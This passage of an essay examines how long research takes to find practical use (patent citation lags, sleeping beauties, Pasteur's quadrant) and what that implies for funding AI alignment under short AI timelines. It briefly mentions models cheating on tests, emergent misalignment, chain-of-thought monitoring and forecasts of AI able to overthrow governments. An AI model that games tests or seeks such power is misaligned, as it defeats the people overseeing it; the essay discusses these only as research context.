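The coefficient ignores citations after the peak, so a brief fad can score as highly as a lasting revival. Older papers have had more time to go largely uncited, and Ke and colleagues warn against comparing papers from different periods or fields. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that researchers still have to choose the score at which a paper counts as a sleeping beauty, although it treats this flexibility as a strength. In *Revisiting Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Yadav, Scholz and Pervin complain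 that the coefficient's values are inconsistent and propose a replacement.

Growth in scientific publishing does not explain the most extreme cases of old papers whose citations peak late. Ke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the citations among physics papers while keeping them in chronological order. No paper in the shuffled data scored above 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

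The measure is now widely used, and the database *SciSciNet* provides it for 52.7 million articles. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) applied it to statistics and picked out the 1996 paper on the lasso, a method that uses the same sparsity penalty as the sparse coding described earlier. That paper's quiet period lasted only a few years, so the label covers short delays as well as century-long ones.

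### From papers to patents

In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked nearly 5 million US patents to 32 million scientific papers. They gave a paper a distance of 1 if a patent cited it directly, 2 if a patent cited another paper that cited it, and so on. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) reports that 80% of papers with at least one citation connected to a later patent through a chain of citations. Direct links took about six years on average, and indirect ones typically took less than 20 years. Computer science was among the fields closest to patents, and mathematics was the furthest.

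Jones concluded that discoveries pay off "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years". The six-year figure supports this conclusion better than the 80% figure does. A paper can join a citation chain because someone mentioned it in passing, and each further link makes it less likely that the inventor needed that paper.

In *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied 23,432 papers from four leading conferences on human–computer interaction, a branch of computing that includes work on touchscreens and other input devices. The papers were on average 10.5 years old when patents cited them, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years, so lags of four and 17 years were both ordinary. Patents had cited 20% of the human–computer interaction papers, compared with 25% of papers from the main computer vision conferences, 11% from those on language processing and 5% from two general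 AI conferences.

*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) is the study closest to AI safety. It covers 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 on fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability. A paper took about one year to be linked to a public code repository that somebody had starred or copied, and more than eight years to reach a patent.

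Both numbers are less reliable than they look. The papers were at most about eight years old, and patents had cited only 6% of them, so "more than eight years" mainly reflects that most had not yet been cited in a patent. The one-year figure may often reflect researchers publishing their own code, since the median paper had only one repository. Of the 219 papers on explainability, the topic nearest to interpretability, 121 had reached a repository and 12 a patent.

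Lags elsewhere vary just as much:

- The European Research Council looked at 6,671 projects that it had funded between 2007 and 2016. The average wait for a citation in a patent application was 3.7 years, though some papers waited ten or twelve (Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023)).
- In British dementia research, papers waited 4.3 years on average for a patent citation and 6.6 for one in a clinical trial. *Machine Learning to Promote Translational Research* (2024) found that only 7% of the 43,091 papers had the first and 2% the second.
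- Kordal, Cahoy and colleagues (2016), in *Discovery Process*, measured how long projects with US government grants had been under way before somebody filed a patent. The median was 11.3 years for projects funded by NIH and 5.5 for those funded by the National Science Foundation.
- *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) cites lags of three to four years in nanotechnology and 20 in the intensive care of newborn babies.

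Some of this variation comes from the method. A study that follows papers forward misses any that are first used after it ends. If three papers are first used after 2, 4 and 30 years, a researcher who stops after ten years will report an average of 3, when the true average is 12. This probably makes the European figure too low. Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from patents and looking back. But they say they measured to the date a patent was issued, and US patents typically take 24 to 30 months to be processed, so part of their 10.5 years may be processing time.

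### Are the lags getting shorter?

The evidence is mixed on whether the wait is getting longer. In human–computer interaction, the median age of the papers that patents cite rose from about five years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* reports that the average lag in clean energy has risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. But *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) found that the wait for a first patent citation was about five years shorter for sleeping beauties published in the early 1990s than for those published in the early 1980s.

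Both trends could partly be artefacts. The papers in Cao and colleagues' data begin in 1980, so a patent from 1989 could cite papers at most nine years old, while a patent from 2014 could cite one aged 34. The median was likely to rise even if inventors' habits stayed the same. For sleeping beauties, the bias runs the other way because newer papers have had less time to be cited. If researchers stop counting citations in 2015, a paper from 1980 can show a lag of 35 years, but a paper from 1994 can show at most 21.

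In human–computer interaction, the age of the newest paper a patent cites has also risen, from under five years to around ten. This is the best evidence of a real change, and it suggests that the lag in that field lengthened, because researchers were publishing far more by then and inventors had plenty of recent work to choose from. None of these studies shows that the lag is generally getting shorter, but the figures for computing and AI end between 2018 and 2022, before most of the recent growth in AI.

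### Citation and use are different things

Some papers are rarely cited even while people use the ideas in them. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal components analysis is sixth on Ke and colleagues' list, and by their measure its citations began to surge in 2002. But the method was already standard by 1996, when Olshausen and Field compared their program with it. Statisticians had learned it from textbooks and later papers, and had no need to cite Pearson. The inventors of RSA likewise took Euler's theorem from a textbook. The long delays on Ke's list are therefore poor estimates of how long people waited to benefit from the research.

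Inventors may also use a paper before scientists do. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* found patents that cited papers while scientists were still ignoring them. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, 16% of the sleeping beauties in physics and 29% in engineering and computer science were cited in patents, a higher share than for average papers. In physics, the wait for a patent citation averaged 13.7 years and ranged from one to 29. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) found that the papers scientists cite most are largely different from the ones patents cite most.

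A patent citation is closer to practical use but doesn't prove it, since applicants cite some papers only for legal reasons and patent examiners add others. Cao and colleagues mention interviews with 36 inventors, who considered 44% of the scientific references in their patents important and another 34% background.

Research can also reach a product years before or after it appears in a patent. In 1985, researchers at the University of Toronto described a tablet that could sense several fingers at once. Apple began selling the iPhone in 2007, and an Apple patent that cites the tablet came out in 2012. The lag is therefore 27 years if measured to the patent, but 22 if measured to the product. In medicine, patent dates usually make the lag look too short, because a company may patent a drug years before anyone can prescribe it.

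In *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, Mansfield (1991) asked companies about their products and found an average wait of about seven years between the end of the academic research and the first sale. But he counted only research from the 15 years before the product appeared, so the average excludes longer waits.

Wide adoption takes longer still. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) tracks words instead of citations and finds a median of 42.7 years between a word's first appearance in a scientific paper and the year its use in patents peaked. Longer and more specific phrases spread faster.

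AI research is often put to use without a patent. Emergent misalignment influenced the training of a commercial model within about nine months, and a patent search would have missed it. For AI, patent lags probably give an upper estimate of how long developers take to adopt a method they can use directly.

### A range for each field

| Field | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI and computing | About 1 year, from paper to public code | 10.5 years on average, from paper to patent; 20 or more for some products |
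| Medicine | 4 to 7 years, from paper to a patent or clinical trial citation | 11 years from the start of research to a patent filing; about 20 for newborn care |
| Clean energy | 5 years, in the 1980s | 8 years, more recently |
| Physics papers that scientists neglected at first | 7 years to a first patent citation, one standard deviation below the average | 20 years, one standard deviation above it |
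| All sciences | About 6 years, where a patent cites the paper directly | Up to about 20, where the link runs through other papers |

All these figures describe research that somebody eventually used, so they don't show how much research is never used. A reasonable range is one to ten years for AI research that developers can apply directly. For ideas from other fields, it is perhaps 10 to 35 years, since sparse coding took 26 years to reach AI safety and interactive proofs took 33.

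## What the cases share and where they differ

The lags in these cases run from a few months to more than three centuries. This table compares the cases on five questions.

| Case | What the researchers wanted | Honest impact story at the time? | Lag | Without this research | Who spotted the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | To understand electromagnetism | Not for Maxwell, perhaps for Hertz | 31 years from Maxwell, 8 from Hertz | Unclear; Flexner asked only about Marconi | Marconi, an inventor |
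| Number theory and RSA | To understand numbers | Not before 1976 | 337 years | Other public-key systems with larger keys | Cryptographers |
| CRISPR | To explain odd repeats, trace germs and protect dairy cultures | Not for medicine in the 1990s; yes by 2008 | 26 years to human cells | Costlier gene editing | Two biologists who studied the bacterial system, then genome engineers |
| Optogenetics | To learn how an alga sees | Yes, by 2003 | 2 years | A slower method | Neuroscientists, though the discoverers had suggested it |
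| mRNA vaccines | Medicines and vaccines | Yes, from the early 1990s | 27 years | Other COVID-19 vaccines | Largely the same researchers |
| Fission and the bomb | To learn what uranium turned into | Not for the experiment, though Szilard had one for a chain reaction | 6 years 7 months | Fission found soon anyway, the bomb perhaps later | Physicists, at once |
| Cancer viruses and HIV | A human leukaemia virus | Yes, but for cancer | 13 years | HIV found later | Cancer virologists |
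| AZT | A cancer drug | Yes, but for cancer | 23 years | Similar drugs a few years later | Scientists at a drug company |
| Emergent misalignment | To learn about models by asking them | For the project, not the finding | About 9 months | Probably found before long | The same group, then OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Sparse coding | To explain cells in the visual cortex | No | 26 years | A similar method, a year later | Safety researchers |
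| Interactive proofs | To understand proofs | No | 33 years | A second group had the idea that year | Safety researchers |
| Chain of thought | Higher scores | In part | Under a year | Others had tried similar methods | An alignment researcher |
| Human preferences | AI that does what people want | Yes, but it left out the commercial effect | 5 years | Perhaps simpler training methods | OpenAI, where some of the inventors worked |
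| Agent foundations | A theory of agents inside their own world | Only a very general one | No practical use yet | Unknown | Nobody yet |

Thirteen of these 14 lines of research have led to practical applications. Most are on the list because they succeeded, so the counts below don't represent research in general.

### Goals and impact stories

In nearly every case, the person who spotted the use already had a goal that the research could serve. Marconi wanted to send signals, cryptographers wanted strangers to be able to share keys, and safety researchers wanted to read a network's internal activity. The main exception is CRISPR, because Marraffini and Sontheimer were studying bacterial immunity when they proposed using CRISPR to edit genes in other organisms.

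Part of this pattern is true by definition, since anyone looking for a use has a goal. But in several cases somebody had asked for the tool before it existed. Crick wanted a way to control one type of nerve cell 24 years before anyone described the algal protein that made it practical. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years before the discovery of fission. People quickly found uses for both discoveries, which suggests that researchers can get more out of other people's curiosity by saying clearly what their field lacks.

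In ten of the 13 cases, the original researchers weren't looking for the eventual use. The exceptions are mRNA, emergent misalignment and human preferences. Of the ten, the work on the leukaemia-virus search, AZT and chain of thought had some other practical aim, and the work on CRISPR and interactive proofs mixed curiosity with practical interests. The other five closely fit Flexner's description: radio, number theory, the algal proteins, fission and sparse coding.

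The cases differ most in whether researchers could have told an honest impact story, and this often changed over time. Nobody could have told one for factoring in 1970, but RSA came five months after Diffie and Hellman published the problem it solved. Researchers edited human cells about four years after two biologists predicted it. Messenger RNA is the clear exception, since its supporters had a reasonable story for nearly three decades before the first authorised vaccine. A demand for impact stories therefore does most harm before anyone has stated the practical problem or worked out the mechanism.

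### Bush and the linear model

The linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research and then to products, is the best-known explanation of how curiosity leads to useful things. People often trace it to Vannevar Bush's July 1945 report to the US president.

In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) wrote that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends" and called it "the pacemaker of technological progress". He argued that new products rest on principles that come from "the purest realms of science". He thought it statistically certain that some fraction of basic research would prove very useful, though nobody could accurately predict the results of any one project. His claim, like Flexner's argument that the successes outweigh the waste, is about basic research as a whole.

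Bush supported some directed research. He credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in time, and he wanted more military research in peacetime. He also argued that the balance had shifted toward applied research. By his figures, research spending by industry and government, almost all of it applied, rose from $140 million in 1930 to $309 million in 1940, while spending by universities and research institutes rose only from about $25 million to $35.5 million.

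One of Bush's own examples weakens his case. He noted that American industry had advanced in the nineteenth century by building on European discoveries, but asserted that a nation could no longer rely on others in this way. The political scientist Donald Stokes replied that Japan had since done much the same. In *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes also points out that Bush's plan for a single, largely independent research agency failed, while his ideas about basic research caught on among scientists and officials.

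Historians disagree about whether anyone believed in the linear model. Edgerton argues in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy* that academics invented it in the 1980s as a description of the past, that it isn't in Bush's report, and that no serious analyst ever held it. People who ran research knew that most of the money went to improving existing techniques for armies and industry. In 1948 Henry Tizard, in effect Britain's chief scientific adviser, said that the most important thing for industry was "to apply what is already known".

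Benoît Godin's *The Linear Model of Innovation* (2011) describes an earlier version of the idea in a 1928 paper by Maurice Holland of the US National Research Council. Holland presented modern industries as developing in steps from basic research to commercial products. Godin's *The Linear model of innovation* (2006) argued that the model took shape in three stages and that official statistics helped keep it alive. Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* quotes the National Science Foundation's second annual report, from the 1950s, which described a "technological sequence" of basic research, applied research and development, each depending on the one before.

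Edgerton is therefore wrong if he means that the idea dates from the 1980s. He may still be right that few people who controlled large budgets acted on it, since an agency that paid for basic research had an obvious reason to promote it. His examples are also mostly British, while Godin's examples, Holland and the National Science Foundation, are American.

The linear model fits fission and optogenetics fairly well. It fits RSA only if one ignores the people who stated the problem, and it doesn't account for research in which a practical problem led to a basic discovery. A food company's trouble with viruses led to the experiment that proved CRISPR was an immune system, and a hunt for cancer viruses helped reveal cancer genes in normal cells. Stokes preferred a picture of science and technology as two paths that sometimes influence each other, in either direction.

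### Pasteur's quadrant

Stokes also objected to placing research on a single line from basic to applied, because Louis Pasteur would belong at both ends. Pasteur wanted to understand microbes at the deepest level and also to stop wine from spoiling and sheep from dying of anthrax. Stokes therefore asked separately whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and whether they consider how their results could be used. He named three of the four combinations of answers after people who exemplified them.

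| | Does not consider use | Considers use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | **Bohr's quadrant:** Maxwell and Hertz on radio waves, number theory, Mojica on CRISPR, Hegemann on algae, the discovery of fission, sparse coding, most early work on interactive proofs | **Pasteur's quadrant:** Diffie and Hellman, the CRISPR test in dairy bacteria, Karikó and Weissman on mRNA, Graham on viral proteins, Gallo on leukaemia viruses, emergent misalignment, agent foundations |
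| **Does not seek fundamental understanding** | **Unnamed:** Ishino's first record of the CRISPR repeats | **Edison's quadrant:** Marconi, Horwitz on AZT, most of the Manhattan Project, Operation Warp Speed, chain of thought, human preferences |

Some of these placements are debatable. The theorists who developed interactive proofs had some interest in cryptography, and the Manhattan Project included new research on the physics of plutonium. Stokes saw no reason to treat his questions as yes-or-no. Several cases also appear in more than one place, because different people worked on different stages.

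The unnamed quadrant contains careful study of particular things that aims at neither a general theory nor a practical use. Stokes's example was a bird guide. In *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, Tsao proposes naming the quadrant after the physicist Enrico Fermi, for work that turns existing knowledge into something people want, such as the atomic bomb. But the bomb's builders had a use in mind, so Tsao is in effect proposing a different classification from Stokes's.

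Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur’s Quadrant*, argues that Stokes did not rank Pasteur's quadrant above the others, although people often misread him that way. In a second, less famous diagram, Stokes showed pure and applied research each advancing on their own, with use-inspired research sometimes linking them. The table above supports Klahr's reading, since important work appears in all four quadrants.

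A large study offers some evidence that work between the basic and applied extremes is often the most useful to inventors. Kaku, Bito and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift*, used a language model to rate about 45,000 abstracts from basic to applied, then trained a simpler model to extend the ratings to 62 million papers. In most fields, patents were most likely to cite moderately basic papers, but in medicine they were most likely to cite the most basic ones. These ratings put every paper on the single line from basic to applied that Stokes rejected, so they can't distinguish a paper that fully pursues both basic and applied aims from one that pursues each a little. An abstract also may not show why the researchers did the work.

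### Sarewitz on goals set from outside

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argues in *Saving Science* (2016) that Bush's faith in free inquiry is a "beautiful lie" that has done serious damage. He thinks science advances fastest when somebody steers it towards solving problems. His main example is the US Defense Department, which paid for early computers and jet engines when they were too expensive or unreliable for ordinary buyers. It also helped create computer science as an academic subject because it needed better computers. By his count, 11 of the 13 technologies essential to the iPhone can be traced to military investment.

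Sarewitz argues that outside goals help because a demanding customer can coordinate researchers, companies and users, and because a technology that works is good evidence that the science behind it is right. Without such a test, he says, researchers can keep publishing unreliable results that only other researchers judge.

Sarewitz's military examples are impressive, but paying for research isn't the same as steering it. Guier and Weiffenbach worked for a Navy laboratory, but they started listening to Sputnik out of curiosity. Sarewitz also chose technologies that succeeded, so his count has the same weakness as Flexner's stories.

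His medical examples are more revealing. In the early 1990s, patient advocates helped to run an Army programme for breast cancer research. It funded studies that led to the drug Herceptin, after reviewers at the National Institutes of Health had turned them down several times. Both funders wanted better cancer treatments, so having different judges probably mattered more than having a goal. After about 20 years and $2 billion, the advocates' leader, Fran Visco, was asking what the money had achieved. Her organisation then set a 2020 deadline for ending breast cancer, which it missed.

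Alzheimer's research shows that a clear, practical goal can fail to keep science on track. Between 2002 and 2012, 244 compounds reached the trial stage and US regulators approved one, which doesn't work very well. Sarewitz blames the habit of studying mice, which are convenient but don't naturally develop the disease. Researchers lacked a good stand-in for the human illness.

Several scientists and writers replied in The New Atlantis' *Must Science Be Useful?* One offered rapamycin as a discovery that a goal-directed attitude would have prevented. The drug, which prevents rejection of transplanted organs, came from soil collected on Easter Island to find out why the islanders didn't get tetanus. But the company that discovered it was searching soil for natural antimicrobials, so the example resembles AZT more than number theory. Jeff Tsao and Venkatesh Narayanamurti made a better objection,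 arguing that science should be closer to technology at some times than at others. Curiosity drove most early work on quantum mechanics, and physicists and engineers advanced together only later.

Sarewitz answered that many supposed triumphs of curiosity began with practical problems. Radio astronomy, for instance, grew out of efforts to reduce noise on overseas telephone calls. He also conceded that governments should support pure research and protect it from demands for relevance, because knowledge is worth having and occasionally leads to new technology. He objected to making it the foundation of a programme with a practical aim. His position would allow such a programme to exempt a share of its research from those demands, as long as the rest doesn't depend on that share.

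### Peiris on discovery and application

The dispute has revived as governments look for cuts. In *Discovery is not the opposite of application*, Peiris (2026) responds to plans in Britain and the United States to shift money towards applied research. She calls the choice between discovery and application a "zero-sum illusion".

Peiris's main example is Britain's work on gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that physicists first detected in 2015 after about four decades of public funding. Researchers at the University of Glasgow adapted the technology that holds the detectors' mirrors still into a tiny gravity sensor, which now monitors volcanoes. Others used their skill at measuring vibrations to turn stem cells into bone-building cells. She argues that in each case the discovery and the application came from the same expertise and funding.

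This is good evidence that one programme can produce both, and that cutting it would lose both. But funders still have to choose, because they can't spend the same pound on a detector and on a direct search for a bone treatment. Peiris also cites estimates that public research repays five to ten times its cost, but these cover broad research systems rather than curiosity-driven work alone. She discloses that she has received public funding for curiosity-driven research.

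She and Sarewitz disagree less about the history than about whether to start with a question or a practical need. The Glasgow physicists found practical uses for skills they had developed to answer a pure question, whereas Sarewitz's military scientists found general knowledge while trying to meet a need. Both describe people who moved between understanding and use, which is easier when neither the funder nor the job title confines them to one.

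### Does alignment belong in Pasteur's quadrant?

The field of alignment fits there well. Stokes quotes the historian Gerald Holton's description of research into "basic scientific ignorance that lies at the heart of a social problem". Alignment matches this description because researchers still can't predict a model's goals from its training, and learning to do so could prevent harm. Like many modern scientists, alignment researchers also study things that technology created. Stokes's example is Irving Langmuir, who won a Nobel Prize for explaining surfaces that scientists had first seen in General Electric's electronic components.

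Individual projects fall in different quadrants. A team that trains a model to stop cheating on one kind of test may be in Edison's. Demski and Garrabrant chose their subject because they worried about AI, so their programme belongs in Pasteur's. But they often followed a puzzle because it was still confusing, and on a given day their work may have looked more like Bohr's.

This suggests asking for an impact story about a problem. A funder would ask what people don't understand and how understanding it could make AI safer, then let researchers choose their own questions within that problem. *Pasteur's Quadrant*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the line between basic and applied research is sharpest when someone is asking for money. It notes that the research behind the transistor moved rapidly back and forth between the two. A story about the problem would leave room for such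 movement in a way that a fixed story for each project might not.

Wartime managers at the Office of Scientific Research and Development did something similar when they set a question and left the method to the contractor. Under such a rule, Graham could have studied any viral protein that might matter for a vaccine, and Betley could have run his leftover experiment without a separate justification. The rule would still have excluded Mojica and Fermat, whose problems had no known application. Supporting people like them would also require exempting a share of funding from the rule.

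Asking for an impact story is useful only if the request is specific. Almost any AI researcher could claim that their work helps people understand AI, and the leaders of the cancer-virus programme gave a stirring account of their problem, but its first step was weak. Even with a specific request, a funder still has to choose between projects on the same problem. One way is to judge the science and the researchers, as reviewers of basic research do, although Karikó's reviewers got this badly wrong.

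Projects that rely on a stand-in also need to explain why their results might apply to the real target. Alzheimer's researchers could all have made the same good case for studying the disease and still found treatments that worked only in mice. An alignment researcher who tests a method on today's models should be able to say why the result might hold for more capable ones, even if the project began with curiosity.

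## Whether a fixed goal and short timelines defeat the argument

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its turn to practical work in December 2025, Richard Ngo replied in the comments with a defence of curiosity much like Flexner's. He thought that asking for theories of change and wanting results within ten years steer people away from important science. For the most important breakthroughs, he wrote, it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance." He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then to imagine them trying before they had a theory, and finally to imagine them considering only plans that might work within ten years.

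Ngo called this a provocative version of his view. As evidence, it has the same weakness as Flexner's stories, which leave out the failures. It also did not matter what Newton's and Darwin's theories turned out to be useful for, or when, but it may matter for alignment research.

### Breakthroughs or steady improvement

Rohin Shah replied that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from incremental work. He listed methods, such as monitoring a model's chain of thought, that could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know beforehand that they would be enough. Ngo wants more research that might explain something fundamental about intelligence, and that people could recognise as successful before they had to rely on it. He considers agent foundations and interpretability almost the only reliably good parts of AI safety. He thinks engineering fixes may reduce the risk,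 but only if people get lucky, and that they can also do harm.

Shah thought this fitted oddly with Ngo's belief that a catastrophe is less than 50% likely. In a complicated situation, the chance of success tends to follow an S-shaped curve as conditions improve. Near the bottom or the top, a small improvement hardly matters, but in the middle many small improvements should help. If humanity is in the middle, ordinary engineering ought to be worth doing. Shah allowed for exceptions, such as someone who thinks the world is either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed but doesn't know which.

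This is a good argument for incremental work, but it does not show that a field should do nothing else. Shah and Ngo also disagreed less than it first seemed. Shah pointed out that "engineering", as they were using the word, included much of what most people call science, and Ngo agreed. Graham's research on viral proteins would probably count as engineering in this sense.

### When curiosity does harm

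Wei Dai, who worked on early ideas for cryptocurrency and now writes about AI safety, agreed with Ngo that curiosity often drives important science, but this worried him. He asked whether curiosity was also "what got humanity into its current mess", since it had driven most progress in AI until commercial motives took over, perhaps in the last few years. Dai would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity. Some dangers of AI are hard for company leaders and officials to see, and a researcher who solves only the obvious ones may give a company the confidence to release a system that is still dangerous.

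Ngo replied that AI researchers in the field's first decades really were trying to understand thought. He thought they set that aside when large neural networks began to produce better scores, so the pursuit of measurable results did more than curiosity to create the danger. He admitted that such an explanation is easy to fit to the past. He suggested checking whether people had been slow to adopt neural networks because the networks explained so little about the mind, but he had not checked this himself.

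The AI cases described earlier somewhat support Ngo, since neither chain of thought nor training on human preferences came from pure curiosity. Fission is a better example for Dai, because an experiment done from curiosity led to a bomb within seven years.

An impact story about benefits would not have alerted anyone in either field to the dangers. One forum commenter, using experiments that make viruses more dangerous as an example, suggested instead that researchers should need a clear theory of change only for dangerous work and could otherwise follow their curiosity. In alignment, researchers could then work freely on a theorem about cooperating programs but would need a theory of change for a new design for more capable models. This rule would miss some dangers, since the work of two chemists bombarding uranium in 1938 would probably have been judged harmless.

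Dai also argued that the world now changes too fast for people to rely on habits such as curiosity, so they have to reason carefully about consequences. But he had just said that people are very bad at such reasoning, and Ngo answered that they should therefore depend on it less. The history of mRNA supports Ngo, though anyone who chooses which curious people to fund also has to make predictions.

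### A payoff in one place

Flexner defended research on behalf of society as a whole, which gains wherever a discovery turns out to be useful. An alignment funder needs the discovery to be useful for alignment. AZT was a success for society, but a funder who cared only about leukaemia would have counted it as a failure.

Suppose a country funds 100 curiosity-driven projects, five of them pay off, and each payoff is equally likely to fall in any of 20 fields. The country benefits from all five, but a funder who cares about only one field can expect one payoff for every 400 projects, and has a 77% chance of getting nothing from the first 100.

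But a funder does not have to spread money so widely. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that about two-fifths of the extra patents produced by NIH funding were in the disease area that received the money. At that rate, two of the five payoffs would be in the funder's own field. The fixed goal is therefore a strong objection to an alignment funder paying for number theory or research on algae, which other funders support anyway, but a much weaker objection to funding curiosity-driven research on AI models.

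An advocate of curiosity-driven research can also reply that nobody knows what people need to understand in order to align advanced AI. If it takes a general theory of how networks learn, a surprise almost anywhere in the study of learning might help. But that doesn't tell a funder which research to support. Not knowing what will work is at least as good a reason to fund several approaches, each with its own impact story, as it is to fund researchers who have no impact story.

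A better reply is that a fixed goal helps people notice useful surprises, as it did with HIV and emergent misalignment. This makes payoffs more likely in a field with a goal than they would be if discoveries came at random. But if the goal is too narrow, people may dismiss a useful surprise, as the cancer-virus programme's advisers did with the hepatitis B vaccine.

Alignment also differs from medicine because a discovery that doesn't serve the original goal can set that goal back. A cancer charity can be pleased that one of its failed drugs treats HIV. But a discovery about neural networks that doesn't help with safety may well help someone build a more capable network, which leaves less time for alignment.

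### How much time there may be

Much of the argument about timelines in late 2026 concerned METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, a small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

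The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Several forecasters changed their minds anyway. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives new forecasts for the AI Futures Project, a group that models the future of AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought they had gone somewhat too far. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published predictions by Paul Christiano in *Paul Christiano* (2026) and by Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and defended his own in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).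 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the longest timelines, which come from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction).

| Who | What they are predicting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
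| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
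| Superforecasters | AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Christiano and Lifland's group assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The panel's experts gave their milestone an 80% chance of coming before 2100, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

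Part of the spread comes from timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's investigation. Forecasters had also been too cautious for some time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and experts less. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already put an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

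Forecasts of short timelines also change quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he put a 50% chance on AI that can replace human AI researchers before 2029, and by November he thought this would likely happen in 2027. The group's model had put the chance of the speed-up they now infer from METR's findings at less than 4%, even for its most aggressive forecaster, so the model was missing something important.

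The forecasters also disagree about what happens after AI automates AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that METR studied only the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, because AI may need data from other kinds of work that it can't collect quickly. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that step.

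A funder can't settle this dispute, so it has to plan for several answers. As Mowshowitz puts it, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### A simple model of the wait

A small calculation shows what these dates mean for research with different lags. Assume that waiting times follow an exponential distribution. If the median lag is 20 years, people put half of the useful findings to use within 20 years, half of the remainder in the next 20, and so on. With a median lag of m years, the chance that somebody uses a finding within t years is:

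chance = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Five years is a quarter of the 20-year half-life, so the share of findings still unused is 2^(−1/4), or about 84%, and about 16% are in use.

| Years available | Median lag of 20 years | Median lag of 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 29% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% |
| 10 | 29% | 82% |
| 25 | 58% | 99% |

These chances apply only to research that somebody eventually uses for alignment, so a funder has to multiply them by the chance that a project produces such research. Suppose that chance is 5% for a curiosity-driven project with a median lag of 20 years, and 30% for a practical one with a median lag of four. With five years available, the curiosity-driven project has a 0.8% chance of helping in time and the practical one has a 17% chance, about 22 times as high. With 25 years, the practical project is only about ten times as likely to help.

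The 5% and 30% are pure guesses. The medians are guesses too, though they fall within the measured ranges for ideas from other fields and for AI research that developers can apply directly. The number of years is a forecast, and such forecasts differ by decades.

An advocate of curiosity-driven research could accept all these numbers and still disagree with the funder. The gap in this example never exceeds a factor of 30, however little time there is. Someone who thinks a deep discovery would do 50 times as much good as a practical fix should still prefer the curiosity-driven project. Ngo and Shah may disagree mainly about how much more good a deep discovery would do, and neither gave a number.

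That limit of 30 depends on the exponential curve, which assumes that people use some findings almost at once. Real lags seem to be less spread out. Patents cited papers on human–computer interaction after 10.5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. An exponential distribution with that average would have a standard deviation of 10.5 years and would put 38% of the citations within five years. A gamma distribution, which can match both the average and the standard deviation, puts only about 21% there. The model therefore probably overestimates the value of slow research when time is short.

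In another way it may be too harsh. Sparse coding was of no use to AI safety until there were language models that people wanted to inspect. Those models now exist, so safety researchers might use a similar idea much sooner. But a theory about systems far beyond human ability still couldn't be applied, because no such systems exist yet.

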